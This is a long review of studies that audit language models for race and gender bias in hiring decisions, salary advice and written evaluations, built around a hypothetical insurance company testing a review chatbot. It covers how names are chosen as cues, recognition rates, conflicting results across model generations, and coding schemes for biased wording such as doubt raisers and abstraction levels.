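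The majority direction is not necessarily the true one, and names strongly influenced it because three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were name lists. This may help explain why names seldom contradicted the majority for race and never did for gender, while dialect contradicted it in six of the nine combinations for race. Many of the differences were also small. The average outcome for Black users was between 0.92 and 1.08 times that for White users across all cues, tasks and models, and samples this large can distinguish tiny differences from zero. Still, two researchers using different cues could easily have reported biases in opposite directions.

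To find out why, the researchers asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| First name (three lists) | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | 0% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.2% | 0.1–1.7% | 0% |

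The model's guess about a user's race usually predicted its advice better than the race the researchers intended to signal. When GPT-5.2 guessed that a user was Black, it recommended a salary $1,239 higher than when it guessed White, after adjustment for the intended race and the reading level of the prompt. The intended race made a difference of only $238. However, GPT-5.2 rarely guessed "Black" unless a label identified the user as Black, so the larger figure may partly reflect the wording of the labels.

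Reading level predicted the advice in all nine combinations, and reading level varied greatly between cues. A cue can change a model's answers even when the model shows no sign of having recognised a group. OLMo never guessed that the writer of a dialect question was Black, yet its answers to those questions differed from its answers to the standard versions by 4% to 8%, a larger difference than for either of the other models.

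Each of these outcomes was a single number or a yes-or-no answer, and the cue described the person asking for advice. In a performance review, the model instead has to write about the employee named and may repeat the name in every paragraph. Tonneau and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that found the same dependence on the cue in longer text, but their data and method can't be used to estimate how large it would be in a review.

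### Why recognition rates differ so much

Gaebler and colleagues had much more success with their manipulation check on teaching applications, where most of the models' answers matched the intended race and gender. The main exceptions were three weaker models, which often refused to answer or wrote nonsense, but when they did name a race or gender, it was usually the intended one. Differences in the question, the names or the other cues in the file could explain the contrast with GPT-5.2's 8.6% to 35.6%.

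Tonneau and colleagues let the models answer "Unknown", but only if the text held no signal at all. This option may explain some of GPT-5.2's low rates, since that model answered "Unknown" by default when a prompt had no cue, but it can't explain the low rates of Llama and OLMo, which guessed "White" for nearly every such prompt. The rest of the instructions may have mattered more. The researchers told the models to look for "linguistic patterns, cultural references, health concerns, phrasing, and implied background", and did not mention names. They also told the models, when in doubt, to choose the group that was more plausible given language patterns in the US population, which may have favoured the larger group.

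The studies also used different names. Gaebler and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn each of 100,000 first and last names from North Carolina's public voter file into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and associations. They trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from these numbers, and kept the 20 full names it classified most confidently for each group. In effect, they chose the names that a language model could most easily tell apart. Tonneau and colleagues used only first names, and one of their lists of Black men's names includes Jackson, Johnson and Jeremiah. GPT-5.2 did best on a list with names like Jamarcus and Tyquan, but still missed nearly two-thirds.

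The teaching applications contained matching pronouns and titles, which would help a model identify gender but not race. The surname probably helped with race. The rest of the application cannot explain the high rates, because each real application appeared under all four races. Any traces of the real applicant's race would have made the model more likely to choose that race in every version, which would have lowered the rates.

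Nobody seems to have varied the surname, the choice of names and the wording of the question one at a time, so their separate effects on the recognition rate are unknown. The rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, and the insurance company would need to run its own check with its own notes. Even a high rate shows only that the model can identify a group when asked, not that it makes the same inference while drafting a review.

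### Rare names and split names

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common name such as Emily may be a single token, while a rarer one may be split into several. The model will also have seen a rare name less often in training, which may make its associations with that name weaker or more erratic. Because distinctively Black names are often rare, a paired test can confound race with the number of tokens in a name or with how often the name appeared in training.

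Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested a search model that scores how well a document matches a query, using 60 first names, most of them used in earlier audits. The model split 44 of the names into more than one token, including 16 of the 18 Black names but only 8 of the 18 White ones. The figures would change for models with different vocabularies, but a researcher can count the tokens in advance wherever the vocabulary is public.

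In Kong's tests, neither the number of tokens in the names nor their frequency reliably predicted how much replacing one name with another changed the score. But the tests suggest that much of a model's sensitivity to names has little to do with race. In a small set of comparisons, replacing a White name with a Black one changed the score by 11% on average. Replacing Emily with invented words such as "Zephyrox" changed it by 14%, while changing a number in the text changed it by only 1.5%. In the main set of tests, swapping names from different races changed the score only 1.09 times as much as swapping names from the same race.

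*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) gave five small open models sentences with a blank, such as one about someone going to a 20th high-school reunion, and asked which of two first names fitted best. Across 300,000 answers, all five models leaned towards the more popular name and away from the more typically male one. Four leaned towards names from the 1980s over names from the 2010s, which may be sensible because many of the sentences describe adults. Three leaned towards White names once the analysis accounted for the names' other properties. The number of tokens in a name made no clear difference.

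The order of the names had a much larger effect than any of these preferences. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the first name listed as the second. The task is also very different from writing a review. The results still show that a model that merely prefers popular names could appear to have a racial preference if a test uses popular White names and rare Black ones.

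### Cues that remain without a name

Deleting names does not make a text anonymous. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 human-written letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They removed the applicants' names and changed every explicitly male word to its female counterpart, such as "he" to "she" and "father" to "mother". They then trained three language models to guess each applicant's gender from the edited letters.

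The best of the three models identified the person's gender correctly in 63% of the letters. Alexander and colleagues describe this as well above chance, but 69% of the letters were for men, so a program that always answered "male" would have done better. A fairer measure averages the success rates for the two genders. The model correctly identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, for an average of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. With about 900 letters in the test, the signal is probably real but weak. The words that pointed towards women included "humanitarian", "delightful" and "children", while "military", "combat" and "humble" pointed towards men.

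Masking such words weakened the signal further. One model's accuracy rose from 61% to 69% after the masking, but only because it no longer distinguished male from female and predicted "male" nearly every time.

Résumés and interviews seem to reveal more. The applications that Gaebler and colleagues redacted still revealed race and gender, perhaps because applicants mention jobs mostly done by one gender or speak in a recognisable dialect. Young and Matthews cite work in which nine open models could infer identity from the prose of résumés without names. In the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues, the languages and hobbies on a résumé were enough to infer identity.

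These traces limit what a company can achieve by hiding names from a model. Removing the explicit signs of race and gender from the teaching applications changed one model's adverse impact ratios relatively little. A test that changes only the name doesn't vary these traces, so it may understate the differences that real employees experience. Lakisha's real notes might mention her church or quote an email in her own dialect, and the model could react to these details even if it ignored her name.

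### Choosing and checking names for a test

At the insurance company, the researcher could start from birth records for the years the employees were born, so that the names suit their ages. The researcher should then pair each Black name with a White name of similar popularity and, where the records allow, similar education among the mothers who chose it. The Black names should include ones like Jabari as well as ones like DaQuan, and the White names should come from both ends of the same range of mothers' education. The most distinctive Black names are rare, so some of the White names should be rare too. If the model's vocabulary is public, the researcher can also balance the number of tokens between the two sets of names.

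To test for race bias, full names are better than first names alone. The surname should be plausible where the employee works, and the same surnames should not all be paired with the first names that most strongly signal one group. To test for gender bias, a first name with matching pronouns is usually enough.

Next, the researcher should ask people to guess the race, gender, age and education of someone with each name. Existing survey ratings of many American names can save some of this work. The researcher's own judgement is a poor substitute for such ratings. Young and Matthews took their Black and White names from the tradition of Bertrand and Mullainathan but chose the Hispanic and Asian names themselves, and they acknowledge that they did not check how people perceived those names.

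The researcher should also check which race and gender the model infers from the real notes with the full name in place. The researcher should ask this in a separate request, so that the question can't influence the review, and should try it both with and without "unknown" as an answer. Asking the same questions about notes with no name gives a baseline. Without one, a model that labels everyone White would seem to recognise every White name. Llama 3.1 behaved much like this in the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues. It labelled about 98% of the prompts with White names correctly, but it also labelled most of the Black names White.

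Dropping every name that fails these checks would bring back the bias towards names from less educated families. It is better to decide which names count as strong signals before reading any drafts, and to analyse the weaker ones separately. If names like Nia and Tanisha produce equally large gaps, class is a less likely explanation. If the gap appears only for uncommon names, their rarity is a more likely explanation. Placebo pairs of common and rare White names can test this directly.

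The analysis should also show results for each name, because one odd name can distort the results from a small set. Gaebler and colleagues repeated their analysis, allowing for the effect of each name. These effects were small, and the differences between groups hardly changed. The number of names a test needs depends on the statistical power it requires.

An explicit label is worth adding as a second kind of cue, with its results kept separate. It leaves no doubt about the group, but Young and Matthews point out that it may prompt a guarded answer, since developers train models to be careful about race and sex. They tested both labels and names on medical cases and found no reliable disadvantage for minority patients with either.

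If the drafts still differ after these steps, the researcher can conclude that this model, with these instructions and notes, writes differently about people with one set of names than the other. If the names are well matched and both people and the model recognise them, race or gender is the most plausible reason. The result does not extend to every Black employee, since many have names such as Anthony or Kayla that are also common among White Americans. Even if the drafts do not differ, the model may still respond to race or gender when the notes reveal it in another way.

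## Paired experiments that measure scores and recommendations

Most paired tests of language models measure a score or a choice, such as a rating out of five or a yes-or-no decision on an interview. In some experiments the models favoured White men, and in others they favoured women and minority candidates. Among models released since 2024, women usually do slightly better than men, and minority candidates do as well as White ones or slightly better. There are exceptions, and the gaps depend on the task.

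### Ratings of real teaching applications

Gaebler and colleagues used the applications to the Texas school district to test whether a model would rate the same teacher differently under another name. For each applicant, the model received a job description, the résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. It wrote a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses. Then, on scales from 1 to 5, it rated the applicant's professionalism, experience and fit, and finally whether the district should hire the applicant. There were eight versions of each of the 801 applications, so every model had 6,408 files to rate.

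*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) covers eleven models: four from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and two from Mistral, all in versions available in July 2024. Its 2024 preprint covered eight.

Before the experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rate the real, unaltered applications and calculated adverse impact ratios. If the district hired only applicants rated 5, it would choose Black and Hispanic applicants at higher rates than White ones. If it also accepted a 4, it would choose White applicants at a higher rate, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates would be nearly equal. Almost all of the eleven models had a ratio below 0.8 at some cut-off, which the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats as evidence of adverse impact. But these ratios cannot separate a model's bias from real differences in qualifications. They also depend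 on how strictly the model rates applicants. Claude Instant gave no minority applicant a 5, so its ratio at that cut-off was zero.

The paired test removes differences in qualifications. The models generally rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones. The racial gaps varied more from model to model than the gender gaps did. If an employer hired everyone who scored above a cut-off, the gaps would change a group's hiring rate by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest cut-offs.

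The researchers then varied the set-up, using only GPT-3.5, to see whether the pattern would disappear. They left out the written summary or the interview, or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model had inferred that the Texas district wanted minority teachers. GPT-3.5 still tended to favour women and minority applicants in every variant. These checks make it unlikely that the result was an accident of the prompt's wording, but they cover only one model and one occupation.

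Missing answers can also distort a comparison. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable rating for about a quarter of the files, and this happened 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for White ones.

The paragraphs on strengths and weaknesses are the kind of generated evaluation that the insurance company's managers would use. Gaebler and colleagues asked for them mainly to improve the ratings. Their main analysis covers only the final hiring score, so it does not show whether applicants with higher scores also got warmer paragraphs.

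### Other results from 2023 and 2024 models

Tests of résumé search produced the strongest evidence of bias in favour of White candidates. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) tested three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They put 80 first names on 554 résumés, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White person. They then compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and selected the 10% most similar to each description.

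White names had the advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men had the advantage in 51.9% and women in 11.1%. Black men did worst and never had the advantage over White men.

The 85.1% figure is the share of tests in which selection rates differed by more than chance would explain, so a small gap counts as much as a large one. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan also chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black names in a large collection of text, which confounds race with how common a name is.

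In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of an application, without providing a résumé or saying what the outcome was. Each prompt included one of 300 first names and, in most cases, a job title and a phrase about the applicant's qualifications. From more than two million emails, the researchers calculated how often applicants in each race and gender group got the job. The gap between the highest and lowest rates ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points across models. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models, but White women had the lowest in another.

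Names mattered most in borderline cases. Mistral's model accepted at least 98% of applicants described as highly qualified and fewer than 1% of those described as not qualified, whatever their names. Among the "somewhat qualified", it accepted 52.8% of White men and 42.9% of White women, a gap of about ten points that would be much smaller if averaged over all cases.

Score gaps can also vary by occupation. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score one résumé for each of ten occupations under 32 full names. They asked for an overall rating, the likelihood of an interview and the likelihood of hiring, each from 1 to 100, and repeated the requests 50 times. Women got lower scores for jobs held mostly by men, and people of colour got lower scores than White people in fields with a larger White majority. The differences were modest, and with only one résumé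 per occupation, it is hard to tell whether the pattern came from the job or the résumé.

When the same researchers asked GPT-3.5 to invent résumés for the 32 names, the stereotypes were easier to see. The model gave women jobs with less experience, and gave people with Asian and Hispanic names foreign degrees or imperfect English. A model's writing may therefore show associations that barely affect its scores.

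Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice involving a named person, for instance in negotiations over a car. The advice was consistently less favourable for names associated with women and racial minorities, and least favourable for names associated with Black women.

VoxDev describes an experiment in which five language models scored 361,000 fictitious résumés on a scale of 0 to 100. Compared with White men with equivalent qualifications, GPT-3.5 gave Black women 0.38 points more, White women 0.22 more, and Black men 0.30 less. All five models favoured women, and most penalised Black men. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, as about 35% of applicants did, GPT-3.5's bias would raise Black women's chances of an interview by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4.

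Comparing average scores by race alone can hide bias that differs by gender. Averaged over men and women, GPT-3.5's scores for Black and White candidates differ by less than a tenth of a point, because the penalty for Black men nearly cancels the advantage for Black women.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues made the broadest comparison across model generations, testing 14 models that eight developers released between May 2023 and April 2026. They collected 6,007 American advertisements for entry-level jobs, sampled to match the mix of Fortune 500 companies in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. For each advertisement, they invented pairs of candidates with the same education and work history, then asked the models whether to offer a phone interview and told them to answer only "yes" or "no".

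GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that clearly favoured White names. Its gap was about as large as the raw gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, and the other four showed no clear difference. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap, at 3.01 percentage points. The table gives the results for six of the models in percentage points.

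| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
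| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gaps as small as 0.18 and 0.37 could easily be chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

Choices between two people show a similar preference for women. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, gave 20 models pairs of documents written by language models, such as two mortgage applications, and asked them to choose a person. Every pair appeared twice, with the names and gender labels swapped the second time, so any difference in quality cancelled out. When the chosen person would benefit, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of cases, and in 54.1% without the explicit gender label.

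In one of Rozado's tasks, the models read two managers' evaluations and decided which employee to promote. This resembles the work of the insurance company's promotion committee, and the models favoured women in this task too. When the chosen person would suffer, for example by being laid off, the models chose men in 51.3% of cases, which is nearly even. Racial differences were tiny and disappeared once Rozado removed the explicit label. The order of the documents mattered as much as gender. When the chosen person would benefit, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time.

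Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found that the preference for women seen with American résumés also appeared with Japanese ones, in all five models they tested. Telling the models to be neutral about gender made no meaningful difference. When a privacy filter removed the names, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

Other recent experiments found little or no effect of race or gender. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, collected more than 400,000 outputs from GPT-4o-mini acting as editor and reviewer for ten scientific papers, which were attributed to 40 author names and four universities. The average effects of race and gender were close to zero, while a less prestigious university raised the share of recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%. All ten papers had already appeared in a leading journal, so there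 were few borderline cases in which a name might have mattered. Some opposite effects also cancelled out in the averages, since women did worse than comparable men at the less prestigious universities and better at the more prestigious ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found no reliable differences between groups, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, as Young and Matthews note. The main exception to the preference for women is the experiment by Keita and colleagues, in which models sometimes estimated higher salaries for male names.

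The wording of a job advertisement can change these gaps. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small open models rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate, using explicit labels instead of names to signal gender and race. Some advertisements used agentic language (words about achievement and leadership), and others used communal language (words about warmth and helpfulness). Women scored slightly lower than men for the agentic advertisements, 6.72 compared with 6.85, and higher for the communal ones, 7.53 compared with 7.11. The difference between the men's two scores could be chance.

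For race, the researchers compared advertisements that welcomed under-represented groups with ones that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. With the welcoming text, Black candidates scored 8.45 and White candidates 7.16. With the "cultural fit" text, they scored 6.25 and 6.16. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for candidates who are not White, because their scores fell further, but White candidates still had the lowest score. The order reversed only when the models played job-seekers and rated their own interest. White personas then gave the "cultural fit" advertisements 7.42, and Black personas gave them 6.88.

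### Why the results conflict

Gao and colleagues emphasise the age of the model as the explanation, and their figures fit it well. But their case for a reversal after 2023 depends on a single old model, and other researchers got different results from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants in the teaching applications. It favoured women but penalised Black men in the experiment on 361,000 résumés, and it followed occupational stereotypes in the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues. When it wrote acceptance emails, Hispanic women did best and White men did worse than average.

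Model updates may explain some of this. Gao and colleagues date their version of GPT-3.5 to May 2023, while Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024. However, the teaching study also included other models from 2023, such as Claude 2, and found the same general pattern, so the models' age alone cannot explain the direction of bias.

Safety training might explain why many models favour groups that have historically faced discrimination. After a model learns from a large body of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid offensive or biased answers. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that this stage produced the gaps they found, and Gao and colleagues suggest that it first overcorrected and later became more accurate. Safety training would help explain why the models that favour Black names in the Hong Kong study also tend to favour women. It might also explain the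 résumé search results, since developers train embedding models to match related texts rather than hold conversations, and probably put less effort into correcting their social bias.

None of these researchers tested the idea by comparing a model before and after such training. Developers of open models often publish both versions, so the experiment is feasible. Rozado points out that the preference could also come from the original text, from the people who write training examples, or from training on the output of earlier models. A general preference for women also fits poorly with Rozado's results, because the models showed little preference for women in decisions about layoffs and evictions. The effect of the documents' order was also weaker or absent in those cases. Perhaps the documents' content decided more of these cases, so gender and order mattered less.

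The task affects the result. GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names when it screened job candidates, but showed almost no average racial effect when it reviewed papers. Résumé search software measures similarity and doesn't judge whether a person would be good at the job, so its results are weak evidence about a model that reads a manager's notes and writes a review.

The difference between ranking and rating does not explain the conflict alone. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favoured women when comparing two résumés but treated men and women more equally when rating each résumé separately. However, the models that evaluated the teaching applications rated them separately and still favoured women, and Tan and colleagues found gaps of about the same average size in both formats.

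Rewording the instructions in the prompt hardly affected the ratings of teachers. Changing the employer's apparent values had much larger effects in the experiment on job advertisements, as did adding a description of Meta to hiring questions. A company's statement about its culture may therefore affect a review more than the exact wording of the request for it.

The use of real dossiers does not explain the direction of bias either. Gao and colleagues found that most later models favoured Black names with invented candidates, as Gaebler and colleagues did with real applicants. The strength of the candidates may matter more for the size of the gap. If the notes make an employee sound clearly excellent or clearly poor, the name is unlikely to change a yes-or-no decision. Researchers who use only strong candidates may therefore miss a gap that a mixture of candidates would have revealed.

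The names and labels used as cues also differ between studies, and Tonneau and colleagues found that changing the cue alone can reverse a conclusion. No experiment has varied the model, task, dossiers and cue together, so it is uncertain how much each contributes. If the insurance company tested scores, it would most likely find a small advantage for women and little or no disadvantage for minority employees, but the published results are too inconsistent for it to assume this without testing.

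### Which models researchers have tested

The audits best cover models from 2023 and 2024, especially GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the Claude 3 family, and early models from Mistral and Meta. Many companies have since replaced these models, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The audits cover 2025 models reasonably well. Rozado tested 20 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gao and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, and Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on requests for advice.

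There is much less evidence on models from 2026. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released that March, and found no clear gap by race or gender. No audit of scores or choices seems to cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest models available to the public in December 2026.

Gao and colleagues often used small, cheap models, even from the developers they included, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models. A chatbot that managers use for performance reviews may run on a larger model with reasoning switched on. This could change the result, since asking models for reasons removed the racial gaps in some versions of the experiment with the Meta description.

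## Coding schemes for biased wording and the human-written letters they come from

To compare two written reviews, a researcher needs a coding scheme, which is a set of rules for turning prose into numbers, for instance by counting the hedges in each review. Most of the schemes that researchers apply to language models come from studies of human-written recommendation letters, and most of those studies compared letters for women with letters for men.

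### Doubt raisers

In *Exploring the color of glass*, Trix and Psenka (2003) read 312 letters for people who had won faculty jobs at a large American medical school between 1992 and 1995. They found that a letter can harm an applicant with very little open criticism, and they coined the term "doubt raiser" for any phrase that might make a reader hesitate. Doubt raisers include plain criticism ("a somewhat challenging personality"), hedges ("he appears to be"), faint praise (a prediction that a man will "become better than average") and irrelevant facts (one applicant's friendship with the letter writer's wife).

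At least one doubt raiser appeared in 24% of the letters for women and 12% of those for men. In addition, 15% of the letters for women and 6% of those for men left out the writer's relationship to the applicant, anything specific about the applicant's record, or any evaluation of it.

Trix and Psenka coded the letters themselves and could see each applicant's gender, so their expectations may have influenced the counts. To limit this problem, Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018), in *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, deleted all signs of gender from 624 letters for applicants to a psychology department and gave them to three coders who did not know the purpose of the study. They found a much smaller gap. At least one doubt raiser appeared in 54% of the women's letters and 51% of the men's, with an average of 0.69 per letter for women and 0.55 for men. The difference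 remained after they accounted for publications, teaching and other parts of the applicants' records.

Blinding may explain some of the drop from twelve points to three, but the studies differ in other ways. The psychology letters averaged 722 words and the medical ones 246, so the psychology letters had more room for hedging. The medical letters were also all for successful applicants, so the sample excluded any letter that had kept someone from getting the job.

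### Standout and grindstone words

Trix and Psenka also counted standout adjectives, such as "superb" and "outstanding", which suggest exceptional ability, and grindstone adjectives, such as "hardworking" and "dependable", which suggest effort. Grindstone adjectives appeared in 34% of the letters for women and 23% of the letters for men. Trix and Psenka worried that readers take praise for effort as a sign that the applicant lacks ability.

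Either the men's or the women's letters can appear to use more standout adjectives, depending on whether a researcher records only if one appears or counts every use. At least one appeared in 63% of the women's letters and 58% of the men's. But among letters that had any, the men's averaged 2.0 and the women's 1.5, which works out to about 1.2 per letter for men and 0.9 for women across all letters.

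Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki tested the idea in 2007 on 886 letters for 277 applicants in chemistry and biochemistry, only 42 of whom were women. According to *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009), they found more standout words in the letters for men but no reliable differences in length, in positive or negative language, or in words about research and teaching. *Gender Differences in Reference Letters* (Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda, 2023) analysed 12,000 letters for more than 3,700 economists and found that writers were more likely to use grindstone words to describe women.

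### Agentic and communal language

Madera, Hebl and Martin based their word lists on a psychological theory that people expect men to be assertive and independent (agentic) and women to be kind and helpful (communal) because men and women have historically done different work. The agentic list included "confident", "ambitious" and "intellectual", and the communal list included "warm", "tactful" and "caring". A computer program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), calculated the percentage of each letter's words that were on each list.

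The letters described women with more communal adjectives and men with more agentic ones, even after adjustment for publications, honours and teaching. But both kinds were rare. The average letter contained about five communal adjectives (0.69% of its words) and six agentic ones (0.81%). A broader index of words about thinking, action and achievement showed no difference between men and women. The 2018 study of doubt raisers used the same 624 letters, so the two studies are not independent evidence about how people write.

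Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations*, looked for the same differences in 2,206 letters from particle physics, where few researchers are women, and social science, where most are. Neither field's letters portrayed men as more agentic or outstanding, or women as more communal. Male physicists did use more grindstone words about women than about men, which is a familiar pattern.

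They then searched without a preset list, removing words that writers used about equally for both sexes. Two of the researchers, working separately, also removed words that did not amount to a recommendation. Of the eleven word families left in physics, nine were more common in letters for men, including "creative" and "talented". In social science, twelve of sixteen were more common in letters for women. Because this procedure keeps only words that differ, it would find some gendered words even in unbiased letters. The evidence is therefore in how consistently the words favour one sex. However, "brilliant" and related words appeared in 8.6% of the physics letters for women and 3.4% of those for men.

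Studies of letters for medical training applicants also have mixed results. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* reports no significant gender differences across 431 neurology letters. When the researchers divided the letters by the writer's academic rank, they found a difference in gendered language only in those written by full professors. *Gender-based differences in letters of recommendation written for ophthalmology residency applicants* reports differences in LIWC categories such as "authentic", "leisure" and "feel". LIWC has dozens of categories, and a researcher who tests them all will probably find a few that differ by chance.

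Fewer studies cover race. *Race and Gender Bias in Internal Medicine Program Director Letters of Recommendation* applies the same categories to race, on the grounds that letter writers tend to describe White applicants in agentic terms and people of colour in communal ones. But a word list built around warmth and ambition could miss racial stereotypes, which need not resemble gender stereotypes.

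### Performance reviews

Performance reviews, unlike most letters, include a rating from the same writer. In *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020) coded which behaviours managers noticed in reviews at a Fortune 500 technology company and checked which ones went with high ratings. Nittle (2021) describes the results in *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*. Managers were more likely to see women as communal, but this did not go with the highest rating for either sex. Women whom managers described as visionary got no better ratings for it. Managers also gave women vaguer criticism and softened it with light praise, then rated them lower than the wording suggested.

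By contrast, *Gender stereotypes, language and performance*, by Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues, found that agentic language benefited women more than men in reviews annotated by expert linguists. In both studies, the manager who wrote the review also chose the rating, so the link between wording and rating doesn't show that the wording influenced anyone.

Vague criticism is hard to detect with a list of adjectives. *Taking the Time* (Nelson, Brewer and colleagues, 2023), a study of 33,456 workplace evaluations, suggests that the substance of feedback may matter more than its tone. It found that women were less likely than men to receive meaningful evaluations, whatever the supervisor's gender, according to the summary *Who gets feedback who gives it*. At the insurance company, a coder could record whether each draft tells the employee what to do about the late reports.

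An employer can also avoid coding prose by having evaluators choose from a fixed list of traits. *From dependable to panicky* describes a study of 4,344 leadership assessments at the US Naval Academy that used a list of 89 traits, each of which the researchers had classified as masculine, feminine or neutral. A fixed list can't capture what an evaluator would add or leave out in a free-text review.

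### How abstractly a sentence describes behaviour

The linguistic category model, which the psychologists Gün Semin and Klaus Fiedler proposed in 1988, ignores whether a word sounds warm or ambitious. It assigns each description of a person to one of four levels:

1. a verb for a visible act ("phoned the client")
2. a verb that interprets an act ("helped the client")
3. a verb for a lasting feeling or attitude ("likes the client")
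4. an adjective ("is helpful")

If a text contains n₁ descriptions at the first level, n₂ at the second and so on, its score is

abstraction = (n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃ + 4n₄) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)

Abstract wording implies a lasting trait, while concrete wording implies an event that might not happen again. Anne Maass and colleagues found that people use more abstract language for their own group's good behaviour and for a rival group's bad behaviour. Madera and colleagues (2018) cite later work by Monica Rubini and Michela Menegatti that applies the idea to gender.

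In a biased set of reviews, praise might be abstract for Emily ("dependable") and concrete for Lakisha ("settled a claim early"), while criticism is concrete for Emily ("filed two reports late") and abstract for Lakisha ("unreliable"). Each employee gets one abstract description and one concrete one, so a single average would show little difference. The coder has to score praise and criticism separately.

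### Differences between the people in the letters

Real letters for men and women could differ because the writers are biased or because the men and women themselves differ. *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants* covers 1,707 letters for surgeons in training. The men averaged the 61st percentile on the specialty's in-service exam and the women the 51st, although their research output was similar, so more praise for the men's knowledge could be accurate. Adjusting for exam scores and publications helps, but no dataset records how warm or assertive somebody really is. Madera, Hebl and Martin acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the women behaved more communally, writers only saw them that way, or writers felt more comfortable describing women that way.

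Bernstein and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing male and female writers who had described the same candidates. This isolates the effect of the writer's gender but not the candidate's. A paired test of a language model can use the coding schemes from the studies of letters and avoid this weakness, because the notes are the same under both names. The size of the gap in human letters is still a poor benchmark for a model, because it may include real differences between people.

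### One pair of sentences under three schemes

Suppose the insurance company's chatbot produces these two sentences from the same notes:

- "Emily trained three new colleagues and settled a large claim early."
- "Lakisha is helpful to new colleagues and seems capable with large claims."

The table codes them with the adjective lists of Madera, Hebl and Martin, with doubt raisers, and with the linguistic category model.

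| Scheme | Emily | Lakisha | Who seems to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic and communal adjectives | None of either | One communal ("helpful") | Unclear |
| Doubt raisers | None | One hedge ("seems") | Emily |
| Abstraction of praise | 2 ("trained", "settled") | 4 ("helpful", "capable") | Lakisha |

Emily's sentence contains no agentic words from the adjective lists, even though it describes two achievements, because verbs express both. Under the doubt-raiser scheme, "seems" counts against Lakisha's sentence, and a second coder might add "capable" as faint praise. Under the linguistic category model, Lakisha's sentence rates higher, because "is helpful" counts as stronger praise than a report of a single action.

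The most obvious difference is that Lakisha's sentence doesn't say she trained anyone or settled a claim early, and none of the three records this. Trix and Psenka's check for specific information about an applicant's record would come closest. The check is easy with a model because the researcher has the notes and can count how many of their facts appear in each draft.

### Word lists, classifiers and language models as coders

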